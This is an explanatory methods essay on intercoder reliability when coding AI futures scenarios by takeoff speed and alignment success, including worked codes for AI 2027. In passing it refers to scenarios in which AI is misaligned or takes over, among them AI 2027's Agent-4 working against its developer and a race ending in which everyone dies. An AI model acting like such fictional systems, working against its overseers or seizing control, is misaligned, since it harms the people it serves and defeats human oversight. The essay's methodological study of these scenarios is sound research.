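# Intercoder Reliability When Classifying AI Futures Narratives

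## What is being classified, and what an empty cell is taken to show

Intercoder reliability is the degree to which people who read the same texts under the same written rules classify them the same way. Social scientists have long measured it for newspapers, speeches and interviews. It now also matters for a newer kind of text, the AI scenario, which describes one course of events in the development of advanced artificial intelligence and ends in one outcome. Think tanks, forum users and governments all write them. For instance, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published the set *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to help policymakers plan.

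A researcher might collect thirty AI futures scenarios and sort them into a table by how quickly AI improves and whether it ends up doing what people want. If one cell is empty, the researcher might report that nobody has described a future in which AI improves very fast and still does what people want, and perhaps add that somebody should write one, or that its absence is a bad sign. How much of this to believe depends partly on whether a second reader, given the same thirty texts, would have left the same cell empty.

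### The grid and its vocabulary

This researcher is doing content analysis, in which readers called coders systematically read a body of texts and label what they find so that it can be counted and compared. The coders follow written rules called a codebook. It lists each variable (a question coders ask of every text) and its values (the permitted answers), and explains with examples how to choose among the values.

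The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* introduces a database of risks drawn from published work and includes something close to a short codebook. One of its variables, "entity", is coded "AI" if the risk arises from a decision or action by an AI system, "human" if it arises from a decision or action by people, and "other" if it arises for any other reason or the case is ambiguous. Coders must still use judgment to apply these short definitions. If someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, both the person and the system have acted, so two careful coders could classify the risk differently.

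The researcher in the example classifies AI scenarios by two variables. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Alignment success is whether the AI systems in the scenario pursue what people intend. Both terms have several competing meanings, but two values for each are enough to make a small grid.

*Invented data: thirty scenarios, each of which states both its takeoff speed and its alignment outcome*

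| | Alignment achieved | Alignment not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 9 | 7 |
| Fast takeoff | 0 | 14 |

A cell is one combination of values, and it is empty if the coders have assigned no scenario to it. The empty cell here is fast takeoff with alignment achieved.

The zero is the count in the table most sensitive to disagreement between coders. If a second coder moves one story from the bottom right cell to the empty one, the drop from fourteen to thirteen changes no conclusion, but the main finding, that the other cell is empty, no longer holds.

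Empty cells also become less informative as the grid grows. Adding a third variable with two values, such as one dominant AI system or many competing ones, makes eight cells. Nine yes/no variables make 512, and thirty scenarios can fill at most thirty of them, leaving at least 482 empty. An empty cell in a large grid is therefore unremarkable on its own, but in a grid of four it looks like a discovery, so the coding behind it is worth checking.

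### Agreement is not correctness

Reliability concerns whether independent coders assign the same values. Coders can easily agree on values that lack validity, meaning that the values don't describe what the text says.

Two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong. In an invented story that runs from 2027 to 2036, AI spreads gradually through offices and hospitals for most of those years. In the last chapter, one system goes from the level of a good human researcher to far beyond any human in three weeks, and it goes on doing what its makers intended. Both coders learned the task from the same practice example, in which a narrative spanning a decade counted as slow, so both write down "slow takeoff, alignment achieved". But the codebook defines takeoff speed by how long AI takes to go from human-level to far beyond it, which in this story is three weeks. The story therefore belongs under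 "fast takeoff, alignment achieved", the cell that the researcher is about to report as empty.

Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, the usual chance-corrected measures of agreement, cannot detect this because they are calculated only from the codes. *TACT* (2026), a procedure in which three AI models do the coding, adds a human check because the models can agree on a wrong code. Researchers code a held-out sample without seeing the models' consensus, settle their own differences, and then compare their codes with the models'. In one study that used the procedure to classify developers' responses by level of AI autonomy, two researchers coded 67 sets of responses and agreed with the models at a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is reassuring for that task, but the check misses any mistake that the researchers and models share, and such mistakes are probably more common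 when coding a long narrative than when coding a developer's responses.

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If a text has one correct value and two coders choose different ones, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell that the data have a problem without knowing which. This is why people test reliability even though it cannot establish validity.

In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), a study of reported AI incidents, two of the authors coded the incidents independently. Their alpha averaged 0.94 over all variables but was only 0.43 for the category of AI recruitment. One coder had filed cases of AI systems dismissing employees under recruitment, while the other thought they belonged under AI supervision. The published results follow the first author's coding, so the reported frequency of recruitment incidents reflects one person's judgment on a category where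 the two coders disagreed. Anyone judging an empty cell should look at agreement on the variables that define that cell, because a high average across the codebook is compatible with very poor agreement on one of them.

### What a blank can mean

People look for blanks on purpose. *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, a call for survey participants, sought "unique combinations, and potentially, new scenario options". Avin, in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, argues that extreme utopias and dystopias absorb the attention and that the space between them needs more mapping. Both are sensible projects. The trouble is that "this region is empty" can express three quite different claims:

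- No scenario in this collection falls there.
- Nobody has published a scenario that falls there.
- No such future is possible, or none is plausible.

The claim about the collection is the most modest, and coder agreement is directly relevant to it. To support it, a researcher needs the list of texts, the codebook, the codes, and a test showing that independent coders put the same texts in the same cells. The 2036 story illustrates why the researcher also needs some check on validity.

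Some published maps lack placement rules and reliability tests. Globaia's *How It Could Go* is an interactive display of 34 AI futures, each a dot positioned by how much control humans keep and how well they fare. Globaia writes that the clustering "reveals something: most scenarios involve surrendering control." The display includes a narrative for each dot, but no rule for deciding how far along the control axis it should go, and no report of a test in which a second person placed the dots. Someone who thinks that people living comfortably under a benevolent AI retain a fair amount of control would move several dots towards more human control. The clustering also depends on which scenarios Globaia chose to include, and eight of the 34 are routes to an AI takeover. I would read the clustering as a description of Globaia's collection and judgement, which is still useful as an introduction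 to the subject, but not as evidence that most possible futures involve surrendering control.

The claim about the literature has every weakness of the claim about the collection. If a story in the collection was miscoded and belongs in the empty cell, then such a story has been published, and both claims are false. The claim about the literature also requires evidence of a thorough search: where the researcher looked, which terms they used, what period the search covered, and what rule they used to include texts.

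Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, show what such a search involves. They reviewed a decade of papers that use scenarios to explore emerging technologies, starting from 555 records and ending with 59 papers. Their database lacked the latest proceedings of a relevant conference, so they searched those by hand and found four more records, two of which made it into the final 59. They would have missed both if they had relied on the database alone, and missing even one text can make a cell look empty when it isn't.

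Their review also shows that an agreement figure applies only to the task it was measured on. Two authors screened abstracts in rounds of fifty until they reached a kappa of 0.94, then one of them screened the remaining 355 alone. That kappa measures agreement on whether a paper belongs in the review. For the variables describing what the papers contain, three authors worked together until they agreed on standard definitions. Such discussion can improve a codebook considerably, but it leaves no record of how often the three would have differed when coding separately, and the 0.94 does not measure this.

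Informal collections have looser entry rules, and sometimes those rules create the gaps. In *60 possible futures*, a list on the forum LessWrong, the compiler invites readers to suggest missing scenarios but adds only those that do not substantially overlap with existing entries and to which the compiler gives at least a 0.01% chance. This is a reasonable way to keep the list short, but it means a future may be absent because the compiler finds it too improbable, so citing its absence as evidence of improbability is circular.

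Different people have separately noticed at least one gap, a lack of hopeful stories that explain how the good future comes about. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful accounts of the world after human-level AI, observes that they "tend to lack a theory of transition," describing a good destination but skipping the dangerous period before it. A LessWrong user made much the same complaint in *Are there any semi detailed future scenarios where we win*, which asks for an optimistic counterpart to detailed stories such as *AI 2027* and specifies that the path matters more than the utopia at the end. This is some evidence that such stories are scarce, at least among the texts this community reads, but weak evidence that none exists. The survey presents its observations as personal takes and says its list is surely missing some visions. Its categories also overlap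 by design, so one vision can draw on several, and a coder would have to turn them into separate variables before any cell could count as empty.

The claim about the future needs a different kind of evidence, because writers' reasons for leaving a future out don't affect whether it can happen. They may find it dull or unhelpful to their argument, or nobody may have thought of it yet. Showing that a combination is impossible requires a contradiction between the definitions, while showing that it is implausible requires an argument about causes. Neither requires a published scenario. Coder agreement matters to this claim only when someone treats the empty cell itself as evidence, reasoning that so many people have imagined AI futures and none imagined this one. That argument depends on the other two claims and fails if either of them does.

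### A grid filled from the other direction

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), illustrates the difference because CFG defined the cells first and wrote the scenarios afterwards. CFG chose nine yes/no parameters, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether anyone knows how to keep AI systems to their developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work. It listed all 512 combinations, discarded those it found "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant", and grouped the rest into about ten types. After rounds of expert feedback, five core scenarios remained.

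Those three grounds for discarding a cell are very different. CFG dropped a US-China arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would be unlikely to escalate over a technology that was not accelerating, a causal argument that a reader can dispute. It left out powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because cases of misuse are more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. Someone who saw only the finished set would find both regions empty and could not tell that CFG considers the first unrealistic and the second plausible.

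Even if CFG had struck out every case of the four combinations it gives as examples of this filtering, 210 of the 512 would remain. Much of the narrowing must therefore have come from further exclusions or from the grouping by similarity. For the grouping, CFG describes team deliberation but no fixed rule. It acknowledges that judgements of plausibility vary from person to person, and it consulted 20 experts to challenge its own. Its account of the method does not mention two people judging the combinations separately and comparing their answers. It would be unfair to call this a failed reliability test, since CFG was constructing scenarios for policymakers, not coding published ones. But without a reported comparison, the empty cells cannot be taken as an independent finding about which futures can occur.

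A better codebook would not have removed all the disagreement either. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions explain much of the apparent dispute about when human-level AI will arrive, but that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Experts who disagree about whether a story could come true have no text to check, unlike coders who disagree about what the story says.

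Some disagreements about plausibility are actually coding problems, and CFG's method contains one. CFG ruled out the combination of a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. A clear front-runner is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. In the list of parameters, a narrow American lead means that the leading American developer is *less than* a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. If the front-runner is American, the two conditions contradict each other, and the cell is empty by definition. But in the passage that explains the exclusion, CFG describes the same parameter as the US being *at least* a year ahead, which is compatible with a clear front-runner. Two people applying the definitions separately might well have found the conflict quickly.

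## Writing the codebook: units, values and silent texts

CFG described the same parameter in two ways because it defined it in two places. A codebook should give each definition once, and every coder should work from that wording. One publication can contain several futures, so the researcher has to decide what the coders will classify before defining "narrow lead" or "fast takeoff".

### What counts as one scenario

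Riffe, Lacy and Fico (2005) separate four meanings of "unit" in their content analysis handbook, *Analyzing Media Messages*. The sampling unit is what the researcher collects, and the recording unit is what coders classify. The context unit is how much surrounding material coders may read to classify it, and the analysis unit is what the researcher counts. For AI scenarios, the sampling unit is usually a publication. The recording unit could be the whole publication, one of its endings, or one claimed pathway, a route by which the author says events could reach an outcome.

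The choice of recording unit matters for a branching story such as *AI 2027*, which has two endings, but not for a story with one. If alignment succeeds on one branch and fails on the other, the whole text has no single correct value for alignment success. Riffe and colleagues discuss the same problem in magazine articles that contain both pro- and anti-environmental statements. They solve it by choosing a smaller recording unit, which for a branching scenario would be the ending.

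Splitting texts changes the counts, sometimes by a lot.

*Invented data: ten texts, of which eight have one ending, one has two and one has six*

| | Counted by text | Counted by ending |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, alignment achieved | 3 | 3 |
| Slow takeoff, alignment not achieved | 2 | 2 |
| Fast takeoff, alignment achieved | 0 | 3 |
| Fast takeoff, alignment not achieved | 3 | 8 |
| Fast takeoff, endings differ on alignment | 2 | – |
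| Total | 10 | 16 |

No scenario combines fast takeoff with alignment achieved if coders count texts, but three do if they count endings, and neither count contains a coding mistake. Counting endings also raises the share of fast takeoffs from 50% to 69%, largely because one author wrote six endings.

Those six endings are not independent of each other. Their author settled the takeoff speed in a shared opening, so all six get the same value. This breaks Riffe and colleagues' requirement that placing one unit should not influence the placement of others. The agreement test counts the coders' reading of that one passage six times, as six disagreements if one coder misreads it or six agreements if both read it correctly. The researcher can reduce this problem by labelling every ending with its source text and reporting how many texts contribute to each cell. The three endings in the fast, aligned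 cell come from two texts. They show that the cell isn't empty, but a claim about how often authors assume fast takeoff should still be based on ten texts.

Pathways are harder to count than endings. Suppose a report says that AI systems could gain power "by hacking, by persuasion, or more likely by some of each". One coder might count two pathways and another three. *Taming our wild data* (Van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues, 2024), a paper on coding language, notes that coders can disagree about the number and length of units before they classify anything. A textbook summary from McGraw Hill therefore calls for separate agreement figures for choosing units and for coding them.

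The ending is the safer unit unless the pathways are the subject of the study. Two people can list the endings separately, settle their differences, and give every coder the same list. They need a rule for what counts as an ending, for instance that the author must describe events leading to it and not just mention it in a sentence. A researcher who later wants totals by text can easily combine the endings, but splitting a whole-text code into endings requires reading the text again. The context unit should stay the whole text, since the opening that the endings share often contains the evidence for a value.

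### What the coder may use as evidence

Coders can read some facts directly from the text. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding verbal data, calls such content transparent. For example, almost anyone can tell whether an interviewee has named an author. Whether a speaker is deliberately lying is opaque, and perhaps only the speaker can judge it. AI scenarios contain both kinds of content. One author dates every advance, while another writes that nobody had time to react and leaves the reader to infer how fast events moved.

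*Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice* (Webb, McColley and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction in coding students' reflective writing, between what a student explicitly mentions and what a coder has to interpret, and treats it as a continuum. One example shows how easily outside knowledge can influence coding. A student wrote about planning treatment for "Leah", who had eaten bad shrimp. The research team recognised Leah as an orange used as a prop in a classroom role-play, and could interpret the passage accordingly. A language model coding the same passage would not have that information.

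Coders who follow AI safety bring the same kind of knowledge to scenarios. For example, a story by an author known for arguing that alignment will probably fail might end "and after that the machines no longer needed our instructions". A coder who knows the author writes "alignment not achieved". Another, who has never heard of the author, thinks the machines may have learned to do what people want without being told. The sentence supports either reading, so the first coder has used the author's reputation to choose between them.

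A workable rule allows an inference only when the author's statements, combined with the codebook's definition, leave one value possible. If AI equals the best human researchers in March and far exceeds every human by June, a coder can infer the takeoff speed even if the author never uses the word "takeoff". A gloomy tone does not justify an inference. The coder should also mark each code as stated or inferred, so that the researcher can recount without the inferred codes and see which cells change.

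A stricter rule that accepts only explicit wording would probably improve agreement, but coders would miss texts that express the same idea in other words. Van Enschot and colleagues describe researchers who identified sarcasm by searching for phrases such as "yeah right", which is easy to do consistently but likely to miss many sarcastic remarks. If coders recorded alignment success only where an author uses the word "aligned", they would miss most fiction and most older texts, and would undercount the cells where those texts belong.

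Authors sometimes explain later what they meant, as Joe Carlsmith did when he corrected how other people had coded his report on AI risk. Coders should record such comments in a separate column. Only some authors make them, so counting them as evidence would mean judging some texts on more material than others, and an author may have changed their mind since publication. When a comment points to a passage that the coders overlooked, they should reread the passage and correct the code if it supports the author's reading. When the comment adds something that isn't in the text, they should leave the code as it is. The rule would be different in a study of what authors believe, where a later comment may be the best evidence available. In either kind of study, the researcher should save a dated copy of each text, because authors edit web pages.

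### Not stated, open and mixed

The values of a variable must be exhaustive, so that every scenario fits one, and mutually exclusive, so that no scenario fits more than one. Riffe and colleagues add that the values should follow a single principle. A variable with the values "one dominant system", "many systems" and "systems under government control" breaks this rule, because a government could control one system or many. Asking two separate questions, one about the number of systems and one about who controls them, fixes the problem.

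"Slow" and "fast" look exhaustive because any real takeoff would have some speed. An author, however, may never mention it. Survey researchers plan for the equivalent problem, and SAMHSA's *What is a codebook?*, a guide from the US agency for substance abuse and mental health, lists codes for nonresponse and missing data among the usual contents of a codebook. For scenarios, one such code is too few:

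- *Not stated* means that the text contains nothing from which the variable could be coded.
- *Open* means that the author says the account holds whichever value is true, as in "whether this takes a month or ten years, the result is the same".
- *Mixed* means that both values apply within one scenario, as when one company's AI systems do what people intend and another company's do not.

The codes "not stated", "open" and "mixed" have different consequences for an empty cell. A scenario coded "not stated" is no evidence about whether the cell is neglected. An open scenario is some evidence that it isn't, because the scenario's author has made a claim that covers the cell. A mixed scenario describes a future for which the grid has no cell, and if there are many of them, the variable probably needs a new definition. Putting all three under "other" would lose these differences. Riffe and colleagues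 advise caution with "other" because the more units fall into it, the less the researcher knows about the content.

*Invented data: twenty scenarios with separate values for silence and openness*

| Takeoff speed | Alignment achieved | Alignment not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 3 |
| Fast | 0 | 6 |
| Not stated | 4 | 1 |
| Open | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the codebook allows only "slow" and "fast", and tells coders to choose "slow" unless the author describes a sudden leap. The slow, aligned cell grows from four scenarios to ten, because coders add four in which the author never mentioned speed and two in which the author said it made no difference. The fast, aligned cell stays at zero, so the map wrongly appears to show that every hopeful author expects a slow takeoff.

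If the default is instead "fast" unless the author describes gradual change, the same six scenarios go into the fast, aligned cell. The gap disappears, even though no story in the collection is specifically about a fast takeoff that goes well. An agreement test would not detect either distortion.

Another approach is to ask a yes/no question about each value. For newspaper articles that cover several countries, Riffe and colleagues suggest that coders record for each country whether the article covers it. For takeoff speed, "no" to both slow and fast would mean "not stated", but "yes" to both could mean "open" or "mixed", so the coder would need another question to tell them apart.

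### Questions that depend on an earlier answer

Some questions apply only if an earlier question received a particular answer. For example, the question about the source of misalignment applies only if alignment was not achieved. The source might be that developers specified the wrong goal or that training produced an unintended one. For other scenarios, the coder should enter "not applicable" rather than "not stated", because a scenario in which alignment succeeds has no failure to explain.

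Crossing two alignment outcomes with three sources of misalignment gives six cells, but the three that pair success with a source of misalignment are impossible by definition. In a table of all six, those three will be empty whatever the literature contains.

Errors on the first question carry over to the second. Van Enschot and colleagues report a study by Zufferey and Degand in which coders labelled how parts of a text relate to each other. Agreement was above 90% with four broad categories, between 60% and 72% when the coders subdivided those categories, and between 39% and 53% at the finest level. Part of the decline occurred because coders who had chosen different broad categories then chose from different lists of subcategories. Van Enschot and colleagues recommend measuring agreement one level at a time, using only the units on which coders agreed at the level above.

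Measuring agreement on a follow-up question only where both coders answered it helps locate the problem, but it can make the whole procedure look more reliable than it is. Suppose two coders read forty invented scenarios. Both code alignment as not achieved in twenty, and only one of them does so in another six. If they name the same source of misalignment in fifteen of the twenty, they agree 75% of the time. Over all twenty-six scenarios in which at least one coder named a source, they agree 58% of the time. The 75% is useful for improving the definitions of the sources, but the 58% is more relevant to a claim that no scenario has a particular source, because an error at either step can leave out a scenario that does.

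### How many values to allow

A researcher coding forty scenarios might allow three values for takeoff speed, three for alignment outcome, and two for whether there is one dominant AI system or many. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, with an average of 2.2 scenarios each. With two values for each variable, there would be eight combinations, with an average of five scenarios each.

The larger grid would probably have empty cells even if authors had no preferences. If each of the forty scenarios were equally likely to fall in any of the 18 cells, a given cell would have a (17/18)⁴⁰ chance of staying empty, or about 10%, which gives an expected 1.8 empty cells across the grid. For the smaller grid, the expected number is 8 × (7/8)⁴⁰, or 0.04. Real scenarios cluster around popular ideas, which makes empty cells more common in both grids. These figures also assume that every scenario has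 a definite value on all three variables, but some will be open or silent.

Finer values also give coders more boundaries to disagree about. Suppose two coders agree on 90% of scenarios for a two-value variable and 80% for a three-value variable, and that disagreements on different variables are unrelated. They would put a scenario in the same cell with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73 in the smaller grid and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58 in the larger one. Out of forty scenarios, they would agree on the cell for about 29 in the smaller grid and 23 in the larger one.

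Raw percentages somewhat overstate the reliability of the simpler codebook. As *Achieving Reliability* explains, two people who pick at random between two categories will agree half the time, but with ten categories they will agree only a tenth of the time, so 90% agreement is easier to reach with two categories.

Using fewer values can also produce agreement by discarding the distinction the researcher cares about. Riffe and colleagues mention a study of soap operas in which coders could judge characters' ages reliably in ten-year bands, but those bands would be little use to someone who needed to separate teenagers of sixteen from adults of eighteen. Similarly, if "fast takeoff" meant anything under five years, coders would seldom disagree, but they would give a three-week takeoff and a four-year one the same code.

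The research question should therefore determine how many values a variable has. If the question concerns only very fast takeoffs, a value for medium speed adds cells and disagreements between coders without helping to answer it. Where more detail is useful, the codebook can group finer values under coarse ones from the start, which is better than merging values after a failed reliability test.

Splitting a decision into smaller questions is another way to keep the detail. Van Enschot and colleagues discuss a study in which coders chose among fifteen characteristics of novels at once. They suggest that a series of yes/no questions might have been easier to answer consistently, though slower, but they don't report testing this. Dunivin (2025), in *Scaling hermeneutics*, tested something similar with GPT-4, which applied nine codes to newspaper passages about the scholar W.E.B. Du Bois. Its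 average kappa against human coding was 0.68 when it received one code at a time and 0.60 when it received the whole codebook. The coder was a language model and the passages averaged 94 words, so this is only weak evidence about people reading a fifty-page scenario.

### A complete entry

Columbia University's *step iv generate a coding manual* lists the standard parts of a codebook entry: a name, a definition, when to use the code, when not to use it, and an example of coded text. The entry below adds a borderline example and an instruction on which passage to record.

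*Invented codebook entry, with invented quotations*

| Part | Instruction to the coder |
|---|---|
| Name | One dominant AI system or many |
| When to ask | Only if the scenario includes an AI system that outperforms human experts at most intellectual work. Otherwise enter "not applicable". |
| Definition | An AI system is dominant if all the other AI systems together could not stop it from carrying out its plans. Consider the period from the first system that outperforms human experts to the end of the scenario. |
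| Values | *One*: a single system is dominant throughout. *Many*: there are two or more systems and none is ever dominant. *Mixed*: one system is dominant for only part of the period. *Open*: the author says the account holds either way. *Not stated*: the text does not settle the question. |
| Include | Count copies of a model as one system if they act together on the same goals. Choose *One* even if people control the dominant system. |
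| Exclude | Do not choose *One* because the author writes "the AI". Do not treat a lead as dominance if rivals could still block the leader. |
| Clear example | "From its first day the Lisbon system ran every data centre on Earth, and no other AI could start up without its permission." Code *One*. |
| Borderline example | "The three systems had always acted through a joint council, though any of them could leave it and block the other two." Code *Many*, because each can still stop the others. |
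| Passage to record | Copy the sentences that decided the value, with page or paragraph numbers, and mark the code as stated or inferred. For *Mixed*, copy evidence for each part of the period. For *Not stated*, copy the closest passage you found, or write "none". |

The entry has an exclusion for "the AI" because authors use the phrase both for a particular machine and for the technology in general. "By 2040 the AI runs the economy" could describe one system or ten thousand. Without the rule, some coders would choose *One* just because the phrase is singular. The rule about copies is more debatable. A researcher studying economic competition might prefer to count a million copies of one model, each working for a different firm, as many systems. Under the entry, the coding depends on whether the copies act together on the same goals, which coders can judge only if the author gives some indication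 of it.

Van Enschot and colleagues warn that examples can bias coders. This happened to the two coders who had learned from a practice example that a story spanning a decade is slow. Giving the reason along with the borderline example should help coders focus on the ability to block rather than on incidental features such as the number three. Van Enschot and colleagues also suggest a flowchart, so that tired coders don't skip steps. For this entry, coders would first check whether the question applies, then whether the author says anything about how the AI systems compare in power, and only then choose between one and many.

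Recording the passage takes time, but it makes disagreements much easier to diagnose. If one coder chose *One* based on a sentence in chapter two and the other chose *Mixed* because of a rival in chapter nine, the first probably missed the rival. If both recorded the same sentence and still chose different values, they need a clearer definition of dominance.

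## Defining takeoff speed and alignment success so that two readers can agree

Takeoff speed and alignment success are harder to define in the codebook than "dominant AI systems", a phrase most readers understand in roughly the same way. Coders who know the subject already have different definitions of these two terms in mind. If the codebook doesn't define them, each coder will use their own definitions, and the agreement test will mix disagreements about the text with disagreements about what the terms mean.

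### Rival definitions of takeoff speed

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines takeoff speed as the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning an intellect vastly greater than all of humanity's combined. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls this the classic definition. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. These categories leave a gap between days and months, and the invented 2036 story falls into it, because its AI took three weeks to go from human level to far beyond.

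Tom Davidson starts measuring takeoff much earlier. His report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy counts the years between AI that could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily take over all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace the people now doing the work. Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving could bring AI to 5%, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world.

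The period that Davidson's definition measures ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Suppose AI takes fifteen years to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it, and then becomes superintelligent over a weekend. That takeoff is very long by Davidson's definition and fast by Bostrom's, but a coder who knows only one of them will not realise that "takeoff speed" is ambiguous.

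Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 based on growth in world output, without reference to human-level AI or superintelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades.

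*Invented data: world output in two stories, with year 0 set to 100*

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 100 | 110 | 128 | 158 | 205 | 300 | 620 |
| Story B | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 116 | 240 |

In both stories, the first one-year doubling of output runs from year 5 to year 6. Story A's takeoff is slow because its output has already doubled between year 0 and year 4. Story B's takeoff is fast because its output doesn't double over any four-year interval that ends before the one-year doubling begins. Its output more than doubles between year 2 and year 6, but that interval includes the one-year doubling, and the four years must be complete beforehand to exclude such cases. A story in which output never doubles within a year is neither slow nor fast in the intended sense and needs a separate value.

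Neither label depends on when year 0 falls. If story A begins in 2028 and story B in 2045, the "slow" takeoff ends eleven years before the "fast" one starts. Critics of Christiano's wording complain that newcomers hear "slow" as "a long way off", even though a slow takeoff in his sense may well come sooner, partly because early AI systems are already helping to build later ones. Some critics prefer "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", which are less misleading about dates but still don't give a duration.

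A takeoff can be both smooth and short. Suppose that superintelligence takes three times as much computing power to build as human-level AI, and that developers triple their computing power every year. The takeoff then lasts one year, even though every trend has continued as before. A coding scheme therefore needs one question about duration and another about whether there was a sudden jump, meaning that AI advanced much further in one step than past progress would have led people to expect. It also needs a rule about which trend to extend, because a reader who expected steady doubling may see a jump in an accelerating curve where a reader who expected the doublings to speed up sees none.

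This leaves open whether takeoff refers to AI's capabilities or to their effects. Davidson points out that capabilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks limit or delay the effect on output. Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by how quickly physical technology, such as batteries and robotics, advances once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. Her measure is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that these fields make in each calendar year. On the fast view she describes, AI improves itself to far beyond human level within months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or less. A coder who looked at capabilities would date that takeoff earlier than one who looked at inventions, and each could quote the text in support.

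*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a forum post, makes a sensible proposal that would be harmful in a codebook. It recommends measuring takeoff by how much useful alignment work people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence, since this matters more for safety than the number of days. But if a researcher defined "fast" as "leaving little room for alignment work", their map would have few scenarios with both fast takeoff and successful alignment, partly because of the definition. The researcher would then report the shortage as a finding about the literature.

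### *AI 2027* under each definition

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) proceeds period by period, with dates, named systems and many numbers, so it should be about as easy to code for takeoff speed as any scenario. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a series of systems from Agent-1 to Agent-4, each of which speeds up the research behind the next. In October 2027, after evidence emerges that Agent-4 is working against the company, the story splits into a race ending and a slowdown ending.

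*AI 2027* includes a table of milestones for the race ending. AI that can do the best human coder's job, but faster and more cheaply, arrives in March 2027. AI that can do the same for all cognitive work in AI research arrives in August, and AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task arrives in December.

*Codes for the race ending under five definitions*

| Definition | Code |
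|---|---|
| Bostrom: human-level AI to superintelligence | Moderate: three to nine months, depending on the start |
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Not stated |
| Christiano: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Not stated in the story up to October 2027 |
| Sudden jump against past trends | No, if the coder extends an accelerating trend |
| Economic effect | Visible from late 2026, but hard to size |

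Bostrom's definition is difficult to apply because none of the milestones is exactly human-level AI, so coders can disagree about when takeoff starts. One coder might choose the superhuman coder in March, and another might choose July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved human-level AI and releases a model better than its typical employee. A third might wait for the superhuman AI researcher, which the table dates to August and a chapter heading to September. If takeoff ends in December, it lasts between three and nine months, depending on the start chosen. The end is a little uncertain too, because being much better than the best human at everything falls short of outthinking all of humanity combined.

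Bostrom's bands are so wide that all these choices give "moderate". But a coder who learned the term from online discussions, where a few months usually counts as fast, would probably write "fast" without checking the codebook.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that the progress they describe over 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Neither statement should affect the code, because the recording unit is the ending, and in this ending AI goes from a good research assistant to superintelligence within a year.

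Davidson's definition can't be applied precisely because the story contains no estimate of the share of cognitive work that AI could do at each date. Late in 2026 the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and by October 2027 an evaluation finds that Agent-4 could automate most white-collar jobs. AI must have become able to do 20% of cognitive work before then, but the text doesn't show when. The date when takeoff ends is also uncertain. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human speed, which equals the thinking time of 15 million people. But Davidson's definition requires enough copies to replace everyone who does cognitive work, and it covers all the chips that could run them, not just OpenBrain's.

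Christiano's test requires figures for growth in world output, and the story up to the October split gives none. The stock market rises 30% in 2026, but that is not output. If a coder assumes that the world economy grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, and that the first one-year doubling started in January 2029, a slow takeoff would require growth of about 37% in 2027 and again in 2028. A coder who finds this implausible will want to write "fast", but the 3% and the 2029 start are the coder's own assumptions, so the code should be "not stated". The race ending raises another problem. Robots multiply rapidly and then everyone on Earth dies, and Christiano's test has no rule for whether goods that robots make for other robots count as world output.

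Readers can check *AI 2027* for a jump because it gives the speed of OpenBrain's research on AI algorithms as a multiple of what it would be without AI help. The multiple rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. That is very rapid acceleration, but no figure is more than two and a half times the one before. The superhuman coder of March 2027 also continues a trend. *AI 2027* cites a finding that the length of coding tasks AI can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that, and it assumes that the doublings keep getting faster. A reader who instead assumes a constant four-month doubling will find that the superhuman coder arrives earlier than the trend predicts.

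Cotra mentions that in the forecasting model behind the story, AI capabilities grow rapidly but smoothly. Under the rule from the previous section, her remark belongs in the column for outside comments. It supports the code here but is not the reason for it.

### Separate questions about takeoff

In this exercise, the coders would have agreed about what happens in *AI 2027* but disagreed about which part of it "takeoff speed" refers to. The codebook should therefore include a separate question for each part.

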